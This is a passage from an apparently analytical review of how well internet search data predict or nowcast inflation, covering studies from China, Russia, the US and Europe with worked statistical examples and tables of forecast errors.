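| Durbin-Watson statistic | 1.47 | 1.87 |

Expanding the keyword list improves the fit modestly. The unexplained share of variation falls from 51.9 to 47.2 percent, so the typical in-sample error is about 5 percent smaller. Both regressions have six components, so the gain doesn't come from extra coefficients. The longer list also raises the Durbin-Watson statistic, which is close to 2 when consecutive errors are uncorrelated, from 1.47 to 1.87. This implies that the correlation between consecutive errors falls from about 0.27 to about 0.07.

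Tang and Lei don't give a benchmark without search data. Past inflation was among the candidate predictors, but they don't report how many of the 71 predictors retained were lags of inflation, or how well those lags would have done alone. Some unknown part of the 0.528 may therefore be unrelated to searches. The lags also start at one month, so the regression as they describe it leaves out the current month's searches, which are the main reason to use search data in a nowcast.

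### How many unrelated keywords pass the filter

A correlation of 0.3 may sound too high to arise by accident. Whether it is depends on how many independent observations the data contain. For n independent observations of two unrelated series, *Assessing time series correlation significance* gives a standard result, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher. The transformed correlation

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

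is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.3, z is 0.31. With 120 independent months the standard deviation is 0.092, so a keyword has to be 3.35 standard deviations from zero to pass. The probability of that, counting both positive and negative correlations, is about 0.0008. Among 1,000 unrelated keywords, about one passes.

Economic series are rarely independent from month to month. If a search index and annual inflation both drift slowly, a single long upswing in each can produce a high correlation over several years. A common correction, which *A global survey of diurnal offshore propagation of rainfall* uses for weather data, replaces n with an effective number of observations:

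N = n × (1 − r₁r₂) / (1 + r₁r₂)

r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each series with its own value one month earlier. If both are 0.77, 120 months contain about 30 effective observations. The standard deviation of z rises to 0.19, so a correlation of 0.3 is 1.6 standard deviations from zero. An unrelated keyword then passes with a probability of about 0.11, and about 100 of the 1,000 pass.

| Correlation of each series with its previous month | Effective observations in 120 months | Unrelated keywords passing 0.3, out of 1,000 | Unrelated keywords passing 0.6, out of 1,000 |
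|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 60 | 19 | 0 |
| 0.77 | 30 | 108 | 0.3 |
| 0.88 | 15 | 284 | 16 |

These counts are rough, particularly in the lower rows. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) point out in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* that Fisher's transformation itself works less well when the series are persistent.

Tang and Lei used monthly changes, which are usually much less persistent than levels or annual rates. If their months were independent, only one or two of the 1,740 candidates should have passed by chance, but 71 passed. Unrelated series would produce that many if the effective number of observations were only about 47. Chance among independent months is therefore a poor explanation. Either some of the searches carry information about prices, or they share something else with inflation.

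### The lunar new year

The calendar is the obvious candidate, because Chinese prices jump around the Spring Festival, the lunar new year holiday, and fall back afterwards. In 2026 the holiday began in mid-February. The CPI rose 0.2 percent in January and 1.0 percent in February, which the statistics bureau attributed mainly to holiday demand, according to CGTN's *China's CPI jumps 1.3% in February, PPI decline narrows* (2026). In March it fell 0.7 percent. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Consumer Price Index in March 2026* (2026) shows monthly falls of 7.3 percent for pork, 10.1 percent for fresh vegetables and 12.9 percent for travel agencies and tours.

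Searches follow the same holiday. The expanded list includes "dumplings", a traditional new year food in northern China, and two brands of liquor. If the holiday accounts for a share a of the variation in monthly inflation and a share b of the variation in searches for "dumplings", and the two series have matching holiday patterns but nothing else in common, their correlation is √(ab). When both shares are 30 percent, the correlation is exactly 0.3, so "dumplings" passes the filter even though it gives the forecaster no information beyond what a calendar provides.

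Using 12 lags makes this worse, because almost any annual pattern can then line up with inflation. Searches for "teaching materials", a term in the expanded list, probably jump in September, when the Chinese school year starts. At a lag of five months, that jump coincides with a February rise in prices. The match would recur in most years and look quite convincing in a regression.

Ordinary seasonal adjustment only partly corrects for Lunar New Year because the holiday's date moves. In 2025 it fell at the end of January, and the CPI rose 0.7 percent in January and fell 0.2 percent in February, according to MNI's *China Feb CPI Turns Negative On Seasonal Factors*. A model with a fixed effect for each calendar month would predict the same seasonal movement every February, regardless of the holiday's date. The moving date also affects annual inflation. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's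 *Consumer Price Index for January 2024* (2024) attributes that month's annual fall of 0.8 percent to a "different-month effect", since the holiday had been in January the year before. A benchmark for Chinese inflation therefore needs a variable for the date of the holiday as well as the usual seasonal terms.

### Choosing predictors with the months they explain

Tang and Lei calculated the correlations for their filter over the whole sample and then measured the fit on the same months. This can create a high R² out of nothing. Suppose ten keywords are unrelated to inflation and to one another, but each happens to have a correlation of r = 0.3 with inflation over the sample. The squared correlation between inflation and the average of m such keywords is

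R² = mr² / (mr² + 1 − r²)

With m = 10, the average of the keywords explains 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.91), or 0.50, of the variation in inflation, though each keyword alone would explain only 9 percent. The researcher reverses the sign of any negatively correlated keyword before averaging, so the chance correlations with inflation add up while the rest of the keywords' movements partly cancel out.

Ten useless keywords can thus fit about as well as either of Tang and Lei's lists. Two more would raise R² to 0.54, as large an increase as the one from expanding the list. A longer list gives the filter more series to choose from, so R² can rise even if the added terms are no better than the seeds. An R² of about 0.5 after such a filter is therefore weak evidence that the 71 predictors are genuine, though it doesn't prove that they are spurious. The significance levels that Tang and Lei report for the components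 have the same weakness, because they don't account for the earlier selection.

Holding back the last two years as a test wouldn't help if the keyword filter had already used them. A spurious keyword with a correlation of 0.3 over all 120 months will, on average, have a correlation of about 0.3 in the last 24 as well. In those 24 months, a model using the ten useless keywords would have an RMSE about 0.7 times that of a benchmark that always predicts average inflation. In new months the ratio would be about 1.2, because the model would add movements unrelated to prices. Niesert and co-authors found in-sample gains from search data that vanished in new data.

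### Other studies on the same plan

The most direct forerunner is *Design and Application of Text Mining Technology for CPI Prediction Based on Big Data*, by Tang, Dong and Xu (2021). According to Tang and Lei, the three expanded 84 keywords with BERT and with TF-IDF, which gives high scores to words that are frequent in one text but rare in others. They first trained BERT further on a general collection of Chinese text pairs so that it could tell whether two terms meant the same thing. Tang and Lei switched to PanGu mainly because it needed no such training, since the choice of training data can change which keywords the model produces.

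In an earlier study of consumer prices in Xinjiang, Zhang, Jin and Huang took more than 300 keywords from Baidu's automatic recommendations, combined them step by step into a single index, and reported an in-sample fit of 99.57 percent. A nearly perfect fit is suspicious when it comes from a stepwise procedure with that many candidates.

*A MIDAS modelling framework for Chinese inflation index forecast* used five groups of Google keywords to forecast the Chinese CPI from 2004 to 2012, with a method that combines data of different frequencies. It reported an RMSE 32.9 percent lower on average than those of its benchmark models. Because this figure is an average, the gain over the best benchmark may be small.

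Researchers still filter keywords by correlation, and their cut-offs vary. *Recovery-Informed Forecasting Strategy Enhancement* (2026), which forecasts Chinese outbound tourism, drops Baidu keywords with a correlation below 0.6 and adds up the rest. The higher cut-off protects much better against accidental matches, as the table above shows, but it does not protect against matches caused by shared holidays. Holidays affect travel at least as much as they affect prices.

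### Newer language models

BERT and PanGu are several generations old. A current model could probably produce a more sensible list from a single request, without irrelevant terms such as "fish gallbladder". Most of the recent research replaces the keyword list altogether.

Mulc and Steele (2024), in *Compressing Search with Language Models*, worked at Google with its records of individual searches. They used a language model to turn every search term s into a vector LM(s) and added the vectors up, weighted by the number of searches vₛₜ in period t:

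γₜ = Σₛ vₛₜ × LM(s)

The result is a fixed set of numbers, typically about 512, that summarises millions of different searches. Misspellings and synonyms count because their vectors are close to the usual term's. A search for a family SUV and one for a Lamborghini get different vectors, although Google Trends would put both in the same category.

Mulc and Steele tested this on weekly US car sales in a period that they hadn't used to fit the model. With the language model's vectors, R² was 0.749, compared with 0.587 for a lasso regression on Google's search categories, and the average error fell from 10.9 to 7.1 percent of sales. When their neural network used only the categories, its R² was 0.538, no better than lasso's, so the gain came from the vectors. This is much stronger evidence for a language model's usefulness than a higher in-sample R². But the comparison doesn't include a model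 based on past car sales, and few forecasters outside Google could repeat it, because the public tools don't provide full search records. There are also far fewer observations of monthly inflation than of weekly sales in each US state.

*Nowcasting the euro area with social media data* (2025) uses a language model to find Reddit posts that contain information about future inflation and unemployment. It reports that the model identifies relevant text better than fixed word lists do, and it tests the resulting indicators out of sample.

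*LLM-Powered CPI Prediction Inference with Online Text Time Series* (2025) does something similar for China with posts on Weibo, a social media platform. One of the words it links to inflation is "soar". The hashtags that most often accompany the word include ones about a 4,000 percent rise in the price of coconut water, a 600 percent rise in the price of face masks, and a 52 percent rise in Seoul house prices, which aren't in the Chinese basket. A search index for "soar" would mix the same subjects without showing which ones people had in mind.

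### What a fair test of expansion would need

A fair test would compare at least three models month by month. The benchmark would contain past inflation, seasonal terms and the date of the lunar new year. The second model would add the seed keywords, and the third would also add the expanded list. The test would be out of sample and would repeat the correlation filter at each step. Comparing the second and third models would separate the effect of expanding the list from that of searches in general. Such a test is feasible, since *Forecasting CPI with multisource data*, by Zheng, Fan and colleagues, reports an out-of-sample study of the Chinese CPI with news, search data and a large set of economic indicators.

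The language model and the text also need a cut-off date. Encyclopedia articles from 2022 cover the swine fever outbreak of 2018, so a researcher who uses them to choose keywords for a test on 2017 gives the model information that nobody had at the time. The training data of a model trained in 2026 would cover the whole 2021–22 surge in world inflation and might even include the official figures. One solution is to use only models and texts from before the test period.

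The other is to test on months that haven't happened yet. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this for a different task. Four language models with web search, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimate economic indicators before their official release, so the models can't have learned the answers in training.

An easier check of the published result would be to replace the 103 added terms with 103 random encyclopedia words that people search for about equally often, run the same filter and regression, and repeat this a thousand times. If random lists often reach an R² of 0.528, the expansion has only given the filter more terms to choose from. Because searches for random words are seasonal too, this would also show how much of the fit comes from seasonality.

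Even a well-designed test might have too few months of data to show whether expanding the keyword list helps. If expansion makes errors 5 percent smaller, as the in-sample figures suggest, and errors are normally distributed, the average difference in squared errors would reach two standard errors only after about 170 months. Baidu data from 2011 onward leave about 120 test months by late 2026, after allowing for the lags and five years to estimate the first model.

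Testing keywords against individual prices would provide more evidence from the same period. The National Bureau of Statistics of China publishes monthly price changes for pork, vegetables, clothing, fuel and many other items. If "pig prices" is a useful keyword, adding it should improve nowcasts of pork prices but have little effect on nowcasts of clothing prices.

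## Forecast tests of indices built from chosen keywords

In *Nowcasting prices using Google trends*, a study for the World Bank, Seabold and Coppola (2015) tested whether search data could improve forecasts of individual prices. They used several dozen price series for food and consumer goods in Costa Rica, El Salvador and Honduras. They built an index of consumer searches for these countries from Google Trends data covering two weeks of a month, and used it to forecast each price one step ahead. Forecasts that included the index were more accurate than the benchmark models' forecasts for about 20 percent of the series.

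Chance alone could produce that share if an "improvement" means only a smaller error. A useless index always has some accidental relation with a price, and that relation sometimes continues into the test months. In large samples, if a researcher re-estimates the model every month over a test as long as the first estimation period, a useless index reduces the errors for about 21 percent of series. If the test is half as long, it does so for about 26 percent.

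The result would be stronger if each improvement had been significant at the 5 percent level. Among 50 independent series, chance would then produce two or three such improvements on average, and the probability of ten or more would be below one in a thousand. But prices in the same country move together. If the 50 series contained only as much information as 10 independent ones, 20 percent or more of the series would improve by chance about 9 percent of the time.

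### Volatile goods and steady services

Search data probably helps most with goods whose prices move a lot. In *Searching for Inflation*, a Norwegian thesis on the twelve divisions of the CPI, search data improved the choice of model for six divisions, all of them goods with relatively volatile prices. It did not improve the choice for the other six, which include services. Even for the goods, the forecasts were no better than those of ARIMA models without search data.

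This pattern is plausible because a new predictor can add little when a price is steady. Last month's rent increase is a good guide to this month's, but last month's gasoline price is little help in detecting a jump that began two weeks ago. Volatile goods can also affect a nowcast out of proportion to their share of spending. Gasoline is only 3 percent of the American basket, but a 10 percent rise in its price adds 0.3 percentage points to the monthly CPI change.

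### Shopping searches in the United States and the euro area

Bleher and Dimpfl used their index of prices searched online to forecast overall inflation. Their algorithm joins Google Trends windows by regression. In its simplest form, it regresses one window on the next over the dates they share and uses the slope as the scaling factor.

The index improved monthly inflation forecasts for both the United States and the euro area. In the euro area, it also helped predict growth in consumer loans and was correlated with loan growth in the same month. People often borrow to buy cars and other expensive goods, so the index may measure plans to spend as well as the prices people see. Either could help forecast inflation, but plans to spend would affect prices later and less directly.

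France and Shi (2017), in *Aggregating Google Trends*, used the names of 100 leading brands, such as Nike, Amazon and Ford, as keywords. Their data covered American shopping searches from January 2008 to December 2017. Google Trends compares only a few terms at a time, so they searched for each brand together with several comparison brands and used the ratios to put all 100 on one scale. They then reduced the data to one or two principal components.

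Their benchmark was an autoregression that used the previous month's CPI. For data that were not seasonally adjusted, it also used the CPI from a year earlier. The table shows the average percentage error of each nowcast divided by the benchmark's error. The models predict the level of the CPI, and the window is the number of months used to estimate them.

| CPI series and window | One component | Two components | All 100 brands separately |
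|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted, 30 months | 1.07 | 1.08 | 94 |
| Adjusted, 60 months | 1.00 | 1.01 | 27 |
| Adjusted, 90 months | 0.98 | 0.94 | 8.1 |
| Unadjusted, 30 months | 1.03 | 1.07 | 65 |
| Unadjusted, 60 months | 0.91 | 0.96 | 21 |
| Unadjusted, 90 months | 0.86 | 0.95 | 11.5 |

The last column illustrates overfitting. With 30 months of adjusted data, the model using all 100 brands had an in-sample error 92 percent smaller than the benchmark's, but in new months its error was 94 times as large.

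Using a single component avoids this problem, but it clearly beat the benchmark only for unadjusted prices and with at least 60 months of data. Part of that gain may be seasonal, because a benchmark with one seasonal term may not fully capture the seasonal pattern in prices. The best result, a 14 percent reduction, also comes from fewer than 20 test months.

There are two other reasons for caution about the test. France and Shi took the brands from a 2017 ranking, so even the earliest nowcasts used names that were still prominent at the end of the period. The benchmark is also a simple autoregression, yet its reported errors are only 0.03 to 0.05 percent of the CPI, about the size of the sampling error in the official monthly change. It shouldn't be so accurate, so the ratios are more informative than the errors themselves.

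The same components reduced errors for unemployment and consumer sentiment by around 10 percent in some windows. France and Shi suggest that the gains for the CPI were smaller because interest rates and commodity prices affect the index more than consumer spending does.

### Combining weekly searches with monthly inflation

All these models need one search value for each month or forecast, but searches are available weekly. Mixed-data sampling (MIDAS) regression, which Eric Ghysels, Pedro Santa-Clara and Rossen Valkanov proposed in 2004, lets a monthly equation use weekly values directly. With one lag of inflation, it is

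πₜ = α + φπₜ₋₁ + β(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) + εₜ

where s₁ is the search index in the latest week, s₂ the index in the week before, and so on. The weights w₁ to wₘ add up to 1. A common formula for them, the exponential Almon, is

wₖ = exp(θ₁k + θ₂k²) / Σⱼ exp(θ₁j + θ₂j²)

The sum in the denominator runs over all m weeks. The researcher estimates θ₁ and θ₂ together with the other coefficients, so the data determine which weeks count most. If both are zero, the model uses the ordinary average of the weeks. The table uses four weeks with θ₁ = −0.5 and θ₂ = 0, which gives recent weeks more weight.

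| Week of the month | Search index | Weight | Weight × index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (latest) | 80 | 0.455 | 36.4 |
| Third | 60 | 0.276 | 16.6 |
| Second | 60 | 0.167 | 10.0 |
| First | 40 | 0.102 | 4.1 |
| Total | | 1.000 | 67.1 |

The ordinary average of the four weeks is 60. With α = 0.05, φ = 0.4, β = 0.002 and inflation of 0.3 percent in the previous month, the nowcast is 0.30 percent with the weighted index and 0.29 percent with the ordinary average. The difference is larger when searches change more sharply within the month.

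The latest week shouldn't always get the largest weight. Because the American CPI covers the whole month, a price jump at the start of the first week appears in full in that month's inflation, but only a quarter of a jump at the start of the fourth week does, and the rest appears in the next month's.

If searches followed price changes week by week, the best weights would therefore be in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 : 4 : 3 : 2 : 1, going back from the fourth week of the month to the first and then through the last three weeks of the previous month. The exponential formula can approximate this rise and fall if θ₁ is positive and θ₂ negative.

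Another version, unrestricted MIDAS, drops the formula and estimates a separate coefficient for every week. It can fit any pattern, but with 17 weeks of searches it has to estimate 17 coefficients instead of the restricted version's three (β, θ₁ and θ₂).

*A MIDAS modelling framework for Chinese inflation index forecast*, the 2015 study by Li, Shang and colleagues, took its keywords from news and combined Google searches into several indices, including one based on principal components and one that accounted for sentiment. The average gain they reported doesn't show how much weekly data contributed. Reviewing the results in *QUIET*, Karpeko (2026) notes that a model with monthly searches had smaller errors than MIDAS at one and four months ahead, while MIDAS was steadier at longer horizons.

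Li and colleagues also found that Chinese households' expectations responded more to price rises than to price falls. An index built from searches that reflect these expectations would tend to react too little when inflation slows.

### A Russian index with five topics

Karpeko, of the Bank of Russia, built an index called QUIET from Yandex searches between January 2018 and August 2024. Its five topics are "Bank of Russia", "dollar", "inflation", "key rate" and "oil". When searches for a general word and a longer phrase moved together, Karpeko preferred the general word, because more households use it and one unusual burst of searches affects it less. For example, "inflation" and "price rise" had a correlation of 0.845, and "inflation" was the more common search.

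Karpeko also considered the keyword "yuan", which Russians began searching for much more often in 2022, but left it out because these searches had no significant relation with inflation in national data. This selection used the whole sample, including the months of the later forecast test.

Yandex data have some advantages over Google's. When Karpeko requested the same Yandex series again, the latest values changed by only 10 to 50 searches, and this didn't affect the model's results. Yandex also ignores repeated searches from the same device. To check this, Karpeko used three devices to search for the rare abbreviation "COPAR" 500 times each in one day, then 200 more times over different internet connections. Yandex counted three searches, compared with 58 on another day when 58 people searched for it.

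Karpeko took logarithms of the five series and used their first principal component as the index, in monthly and weekly versions. The table shows each topic's share of the component for Russia as a whole.

| Topic | Monthly index | Weekly index |
|---|---|---|
| "Bank of Russia" | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| "Inflation" | 21.7% | 22.4% |
| "Dollar" | 20.5% | 19.2% |
| "Oil" | 17.7% | 18.7% |
| "Key rate" | 16.2% | 15.7% |
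| Variation in searches that the component covers | 73.2% | 71.4% |

The shares are close to 20 percent each, so a simple average of the five standardised series would give nearly the same index, and the forecaster would not have to re-estimate the weights as new data arrive. The high coverage means that the five topics mostly rise and fall together, although they refer to different things. The index therefore seems to measure general economic worry more than interest in prices.

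The main regression models monthly inflation using inflation in the previous month, changes in the index over the current and previous three months, household spending, unemployment and the exchange rate. It also has a separate term for March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A one-unit increase in the index is associated with 0.39 percentage points more inflation in the same month. The coefficients for the next three months are 0.26, 0.25 and 0.20, and further lags showed no significant effects after about four months.

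This regression has an adjusted R² of 0.926, but only part of that fit comes from the searches. The March 2022 term accounts for a jump of 7.4 percentage points. In a similar regression for 79 Russian regions, adjusted R² is 0.835 with all the terms and 0.299 with searches alone.

The timing of the relation also changed. Before February 2022, only searches in the current month were significantly related to national inflation. From May 2022, the strongest relation was with searches one month earlier. A model estimated on the calmer years would have predicted the effect too soon.

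Karpeko also tried an alternative index to distinguish worry about rising prices from interest in falling ones. It subtracts searches for "price decrease" from those for "price rise" and divides by the highest monthly total of the two. Searches about rising prices always outnumbered the others during the period, so the index was never negative. It fitted slightly better than QUIET in the national regression, with an adjusted R² of 0.938, but slightly worse in the regions.

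### Russian forecasts from one to twelve months ahead

For the forecast test, Karpeko first estimated the models on data up to August 2023, then added one month at a time until August 2024. The benchmark is an autoregression with one lag. The table shows relative RMSEs, calculated from Karpeko's results for Russia as a whole. The business survey covers firms' own price plans, and the household survey covers expected inflation over the next year.

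| Months ahead | Forecasts | Monthly searches | Weekly searches (MIDAS) | Business survey | Household survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.94 | 1.59 | 0.99 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.90 | 1.37 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.93 | 1.11 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.92 | 1.36 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
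| 8 | 5 | 1.24 | 1.65 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 4 | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| 11 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| Average | 78 | 0.96 | 1.16 | 0.91 | 1.16 |

One month ahead, the weekly search index reduced the forecast error from 0.238 to 0.189 percentage points. Both figures are labeled RMSEs, but they are average absolute errors, because each RMSE was calculated for a single month and then averaged over the 12 forecasts. Monthly searches reduced errors by 6 to 12 percent at four of the first five horizons and made no difference at the other. From six to nine months ahead, the business survey was the best predictor.

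The weekly model's large errors from the fourth month onwards look like overfitting. It has 17 coefficients for searches, compared with 4 in the monthly model, which brings its total to 26 rather than 13, excluding the constant. For the first forecasts, there were at most 68 months of data to estimate these coefficients. By the formula for ordinary least squares given earlier, the additional coefficients would raise the RMSE by about 15 percent even if the weekly values were as informative as the monthly ones. Averaged over all horizons, the weekly model's RMSE was 21 percent higher than the monthly model's. The weekly model also fitted the past best, with an in-sample error about half the autoregression's.

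Karpeko didn't test the restricted version of MIDAS, which needs far fewer coefficients. The results show that 17 separate weekly coefficients are too many for this sample, but not whether weekly searches would help with a simpler set of weights.

The comparison with the autoregression also overstates what searches contributed, because the search models include spending, unemployment and the exchange rate, which the autoregression lacks. The models using the two surveys are a fairer comparison because they include the same additional variables. One month ahead, monthly searches forecast only slightly better than the business survey. The household survey did much worse than the autoregression at short horizons, so the additional variables don't guarantee a better forecast.

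The table measures how well the index forecasts inflation, and it may understate how much searches would improve a nowcast. Karpeko moved all the predictors back by the length of the forecast, so a forecast for June made one month ahead uses searches up to May. A nowcast for June could also use June's searches, and same-month searches had the largest coefficient in the main regression.

Karpeko also chose the number of lags by how well the models fitted the full sample, including the test year. This probably favours the search models only slightly, because all the models with monthly data use the same few lags, but the average gain is also small, at 4 percent.

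### Better results near Moscow

Karpeko repeated the exercise for 79 regions with Yandex data, because Google's regional data were incomplete. One month ahead, both monthly and weekly searches reduced the RMSE by about 7 percent relative to the autoregression. Over all horizons the reduction was only 1 to 2 percent. Weekly searches did better at 8 to 12 months, reducing errors by 6 percent, but that comparison is based on just 15 forecasts per model.

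Errors differed between the separate models for Russia's federal districts. With monthly searches, the average RMSE was 0.374 percentage points in the Central district around Moscow, 0.459 in the Far East and 0.526 in the North Caucasus. Karpeko gives no separate autoregression for each district, so the Central district's lower error may only mean that inflation there is easier to predict.

The in-sample results are more informative here because they use searches alone. Adjusted R² falls by about 0.026 each time the distance from Moscow doubles, and distance accounts for 31 percent of the differences in adjusted R² between regions. Karpeko suspected that poor internet connections were partly responsible. The share of failed mobile internet sessions explains only 7 percent of the differences overall, but 20 percent among regions where more than 7 percent of sessions failed.

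Distance could also matter because the five topics are national or international. The dollar exchange rate and key rate are the same in every region, but prices in the Far East may depend more on local transport costs, which none of the topics covers. Local searches for food or fuel prices might track inflation better there, although they would be rarer and therefore noisier.

### What the more successful keyword sets have in common

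The best-documented gains come from a few popular terms combined into one index. QUIET has five topics, and Shcherbakov's most accurate Russian model combined four similar groups of keywords. A single index needs only a few coefficients, which is why the 100 brands sometimes helped when combined into one component, even though they gave absurd nowcasts as separate predictors.

The successful terms also concern prices or events that can affect prices within a few months. Bleher and Dimpfl used searches for prices, and the Russian studies used searches about the currency and monetary policy. Brand searches, which have a weaker link to prices, helped less reliably. Karpeko's short-horizon gains fit this pattern, because people look up the dollar when its exchange rate moves, not half a year later.

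The two Russian results are not independent, however, because they are based on the same search engine and nearly the same topics, and their test periods overlap from January to August 2024. Terms such as "dollar" and "key rate" may also predict inflation better in Russia, where the rouble and interest rates have moved sharply, than in a country with a stable currency.

Researchers could now test QUIET on new data. Karpeko's sample ends in August 2024, so more than two years of later Russian inflation figures were not used to choose the topics or lags. A forecaster could keep both unchanged, recalculate the component each month from earlier data, and compare the nowcasts with those of the same model without search data.

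## Forecast tests that use variable selection, shrinkage or random forests

The Russian indices avoid overfitting by using only four or five topics. Another approach is to put dozens or hundreds of search series into a model and estimate which ones matter. Niesert, Oorschot and colleagues (2019), in *Can Google Search Data Help Predict Macroeconomic Series?*, tested this for inflation in five countries. Search data slightly improved the fit to past inflation in every country but didn't reliably improve nowcasts of new months.

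### Sixty categories and up to a hundred search terms

Niesert and colleagues nowcast inflation, unemployment and consumer confidence in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and Japan, using data from February 2004 to December 2016. For each target in each country, they chose about 60 of Google's search categories based on Google's descriptions. They then used Google Correlate, a now-discontinued matching tool, to add at most 50 terms positively correlated with the target and at most 50 negatively correlated with it.

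Their model extends one that Scott and Varian set out in *Bayesian Variable Selection for Nowcasting Economic Time Series* (2014). For inflation, it is

πₜ = μₜ + β₁x₁ₜ + … + βₙxₙₜ + εₜ

μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here μₜ is the underlying level of inflation, which drifts by a random amount uₜ each month. The search series are x₁ₜ to xₙₜ, and εₜ is the temporary part of inflation that they don't explain. Spike-and-slab selection decides which series to include. The researchers set the expected number of useful series to five, so each series starts with an inclusion probability of about 8 percent when there are 60 candidates and about 3 percent when there are 160.

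The benchmark is the same model without the search series. Its nowcast moves part of the way from the previous nowcast towards the latest official figure. If the previous nowcast was 2.0 percent, the latest official figure is 2.5 percent and the model moves 80 percent of the way, the next nowcast is 2.4 percent.

For the out-of-sample test, Niesert and colleagues first estimated the model on data up to August 2012, then nowcast the remaining 50 months, adding each month's data as they went. They gave Google Correlate only past inflation figures and updated its list of search terms every January, so the nowcasts for 2015 used terms chosen from data up to December 2014.

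### Small gains that disappeared in new months

The table shows relative RMSEs for inflation, calculated from Niesert and colleagues' results. Each cell has two values because they used two algorithms to search for good combinations of series. They could not obtain Google Correlate terms for Canadian or British inflation.

| Country | Categories, in-sample | Categories, out-of-sample | Categories and Correlate terms, in-sample | Categories and Correlate terms, out-of-sample |
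|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.997, 0.999 | 1.015, 1.013 | 0.996, 0.990 | 1.013, 1.005 |
| Germany | 0.948, 0.965 | 1.004, 0.962 | 0.981, 0.952 | 0.992, 0.999 |
| Canada | 0.975, 0.985 | 1.002, 0.984 | – | – |
| Japan | 0.995, 0.992 | 1.000, 1.004 | 0.996, 0.995 | 1.002, 1.014 |
| United Kingdom | 0.999, 0.997 | 1.020, 1.008 | – | – |

All 16 in-sample errors are smaller than the benchmark's, but 12 of the 16 out-of-sample errors are larger, though by no more than 2 percent. The in-sample gains also depend on the error measure. By average absolute error, which gives less weight to large misses, adding search data made the in-sample nowcasts worse in half of the 16 comparisons.

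The largest out-of-sample improvement was for Germany, where categories reduced the RMSE by almost 4 percent, from 0.263 to 0.253 percentage points. Only one of the two algorithms produced this gain, and the other gave a slightly larger error than the benchmark. Both algorithms estimate the same model from the same data, so their nowcasts should be nearly identical, but their errors differ by at least as much as the gain.

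The method could find useful searches when they existed. For American unemployment, it reduced the out-of-sample RMSE by 4 to 7 percent. Niesert and colleagues suggest that searches are more useful for unemployment than for inflation because people know whether they have lost their job and search accordingly, while few know the current inflation rate. In Germany, however, adding search data increased the error for unemployment by 7 to 8 percent.

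### Why 77 of 89 keywords failed

Scott and Varian had already warned that the best matches from Google Correlate often made no economic sense. Niesert and colleagues counted how many of the American terms were spurious, which they defined as having a correlation with the target in the test months that was less than half the earlier correlation.

| American target | Spurious terms |
|---|---|
| Inflation | 77 of 89 |
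| Consumer confidence | 48 of 89 |
| Unemployment | 1 |

The one spurious term for unemployment was "spider solitaire", a card game.

Accidental matches from such a tool can also crowd out genuine ones. Suppose the first 104 months of inflation data contain only as much information as 30 independent months, because inflation changes slowly. By Fisher's formula from the section on in-sample regressions, the 50 best matches among a million unrelated terms would have correlations above about 0.63. A genuine keyword with a correlation of 0.5 would not be among the top 50. The cut-off rises with the number of candidate terms.

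The count of 77 may be somewhat too high, because a genuine correlation also falls when inflation becomes steadier. If searches follow inflation with a constant amount of noise and a correlation of 0.7, the correlation drops to 0.31 when inflation varies only a third as much. The search term would then count as spurious even though people had not changed their behaviour. The count for unemployment may be too low, because American unemployment fell almost continuously during the test months, so any search term that was also declining could keep its correlation. These effects are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 77 and 1.

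### Fewer categories and years of low inflation

Niesert and colleagues also repeated the American test with only 10 to 20 categories for each target, to check whether they had given the model too many. They tried weekly data and other ways of preparing the monthly series as well. Search data still improved forecasts of unemployment but didn't consistently improve those of inflation or consumer confidence, so having too many categories doesn't explain the result.

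The way the data were prepared might explain the results. Every version used the change in each category's search index from one period to the next, which, as shown earlier, can leave mostly sampling noise. None tested the level of searches.

The test period was also unfavourable. American annual inflation stayed below 2.5 percent from September 2012 to December 2016, well under the attention threshold of 3.55 percent that Korenok and colleagues estimated. Marcellino and Stevanovic likewise found that searches helped after 2020 but not when inflation was lowest. Niesert and colleagues' findings are therefore good evidence that broad search categories don't help in calm years, but weaker evidence about an inflation surge. They also don't rule out that specific terms such as "petrol price" could help. Niesert and colleagues suggest that inflation researchers may do better by picking terms by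 hand.

### Searches as a guide to other indicators

Koop and Onorante (2013), in *Macroeconomic Nowcasting Using Google Probabilities*, suggested that searches for "oil price" may show that oil has become important for inflation, even though they don't reveal whether the price is rising or falling. They therefore used searches to decide which economic indicators to put in the model, and took the direction from the indicators themselves.

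They had eight American indicators, including wages, unemployment, oil prices and the money supply. For each one, they averaged the Google Trends indices of related terms, with a mean of more than 20 terms per indicator. Each indicator can be in or out of a regression, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible regressions. If zᵢ is the search index for indicator i divided by 100, the weight of a regression is the product of zᵢ for every indicator it includes and 1 − zᵢ for every indicator it leaves out. The table gives an example with two indicators, where the index is 80 for oil and 30 for wages.

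| Indicators in the regression | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Oil only | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Oil and wages | 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Wages only | 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.06 |

Koop and Onorante compared using these weights to average the nowcasts of all the regressions with using them to select the regression with the largest weight each month. They also tried ordinary weights, which depend on how well each regression has predicted inflation in the past, and an equal mixture of the two kinds. In all versions, the regression coefficients can change over time.

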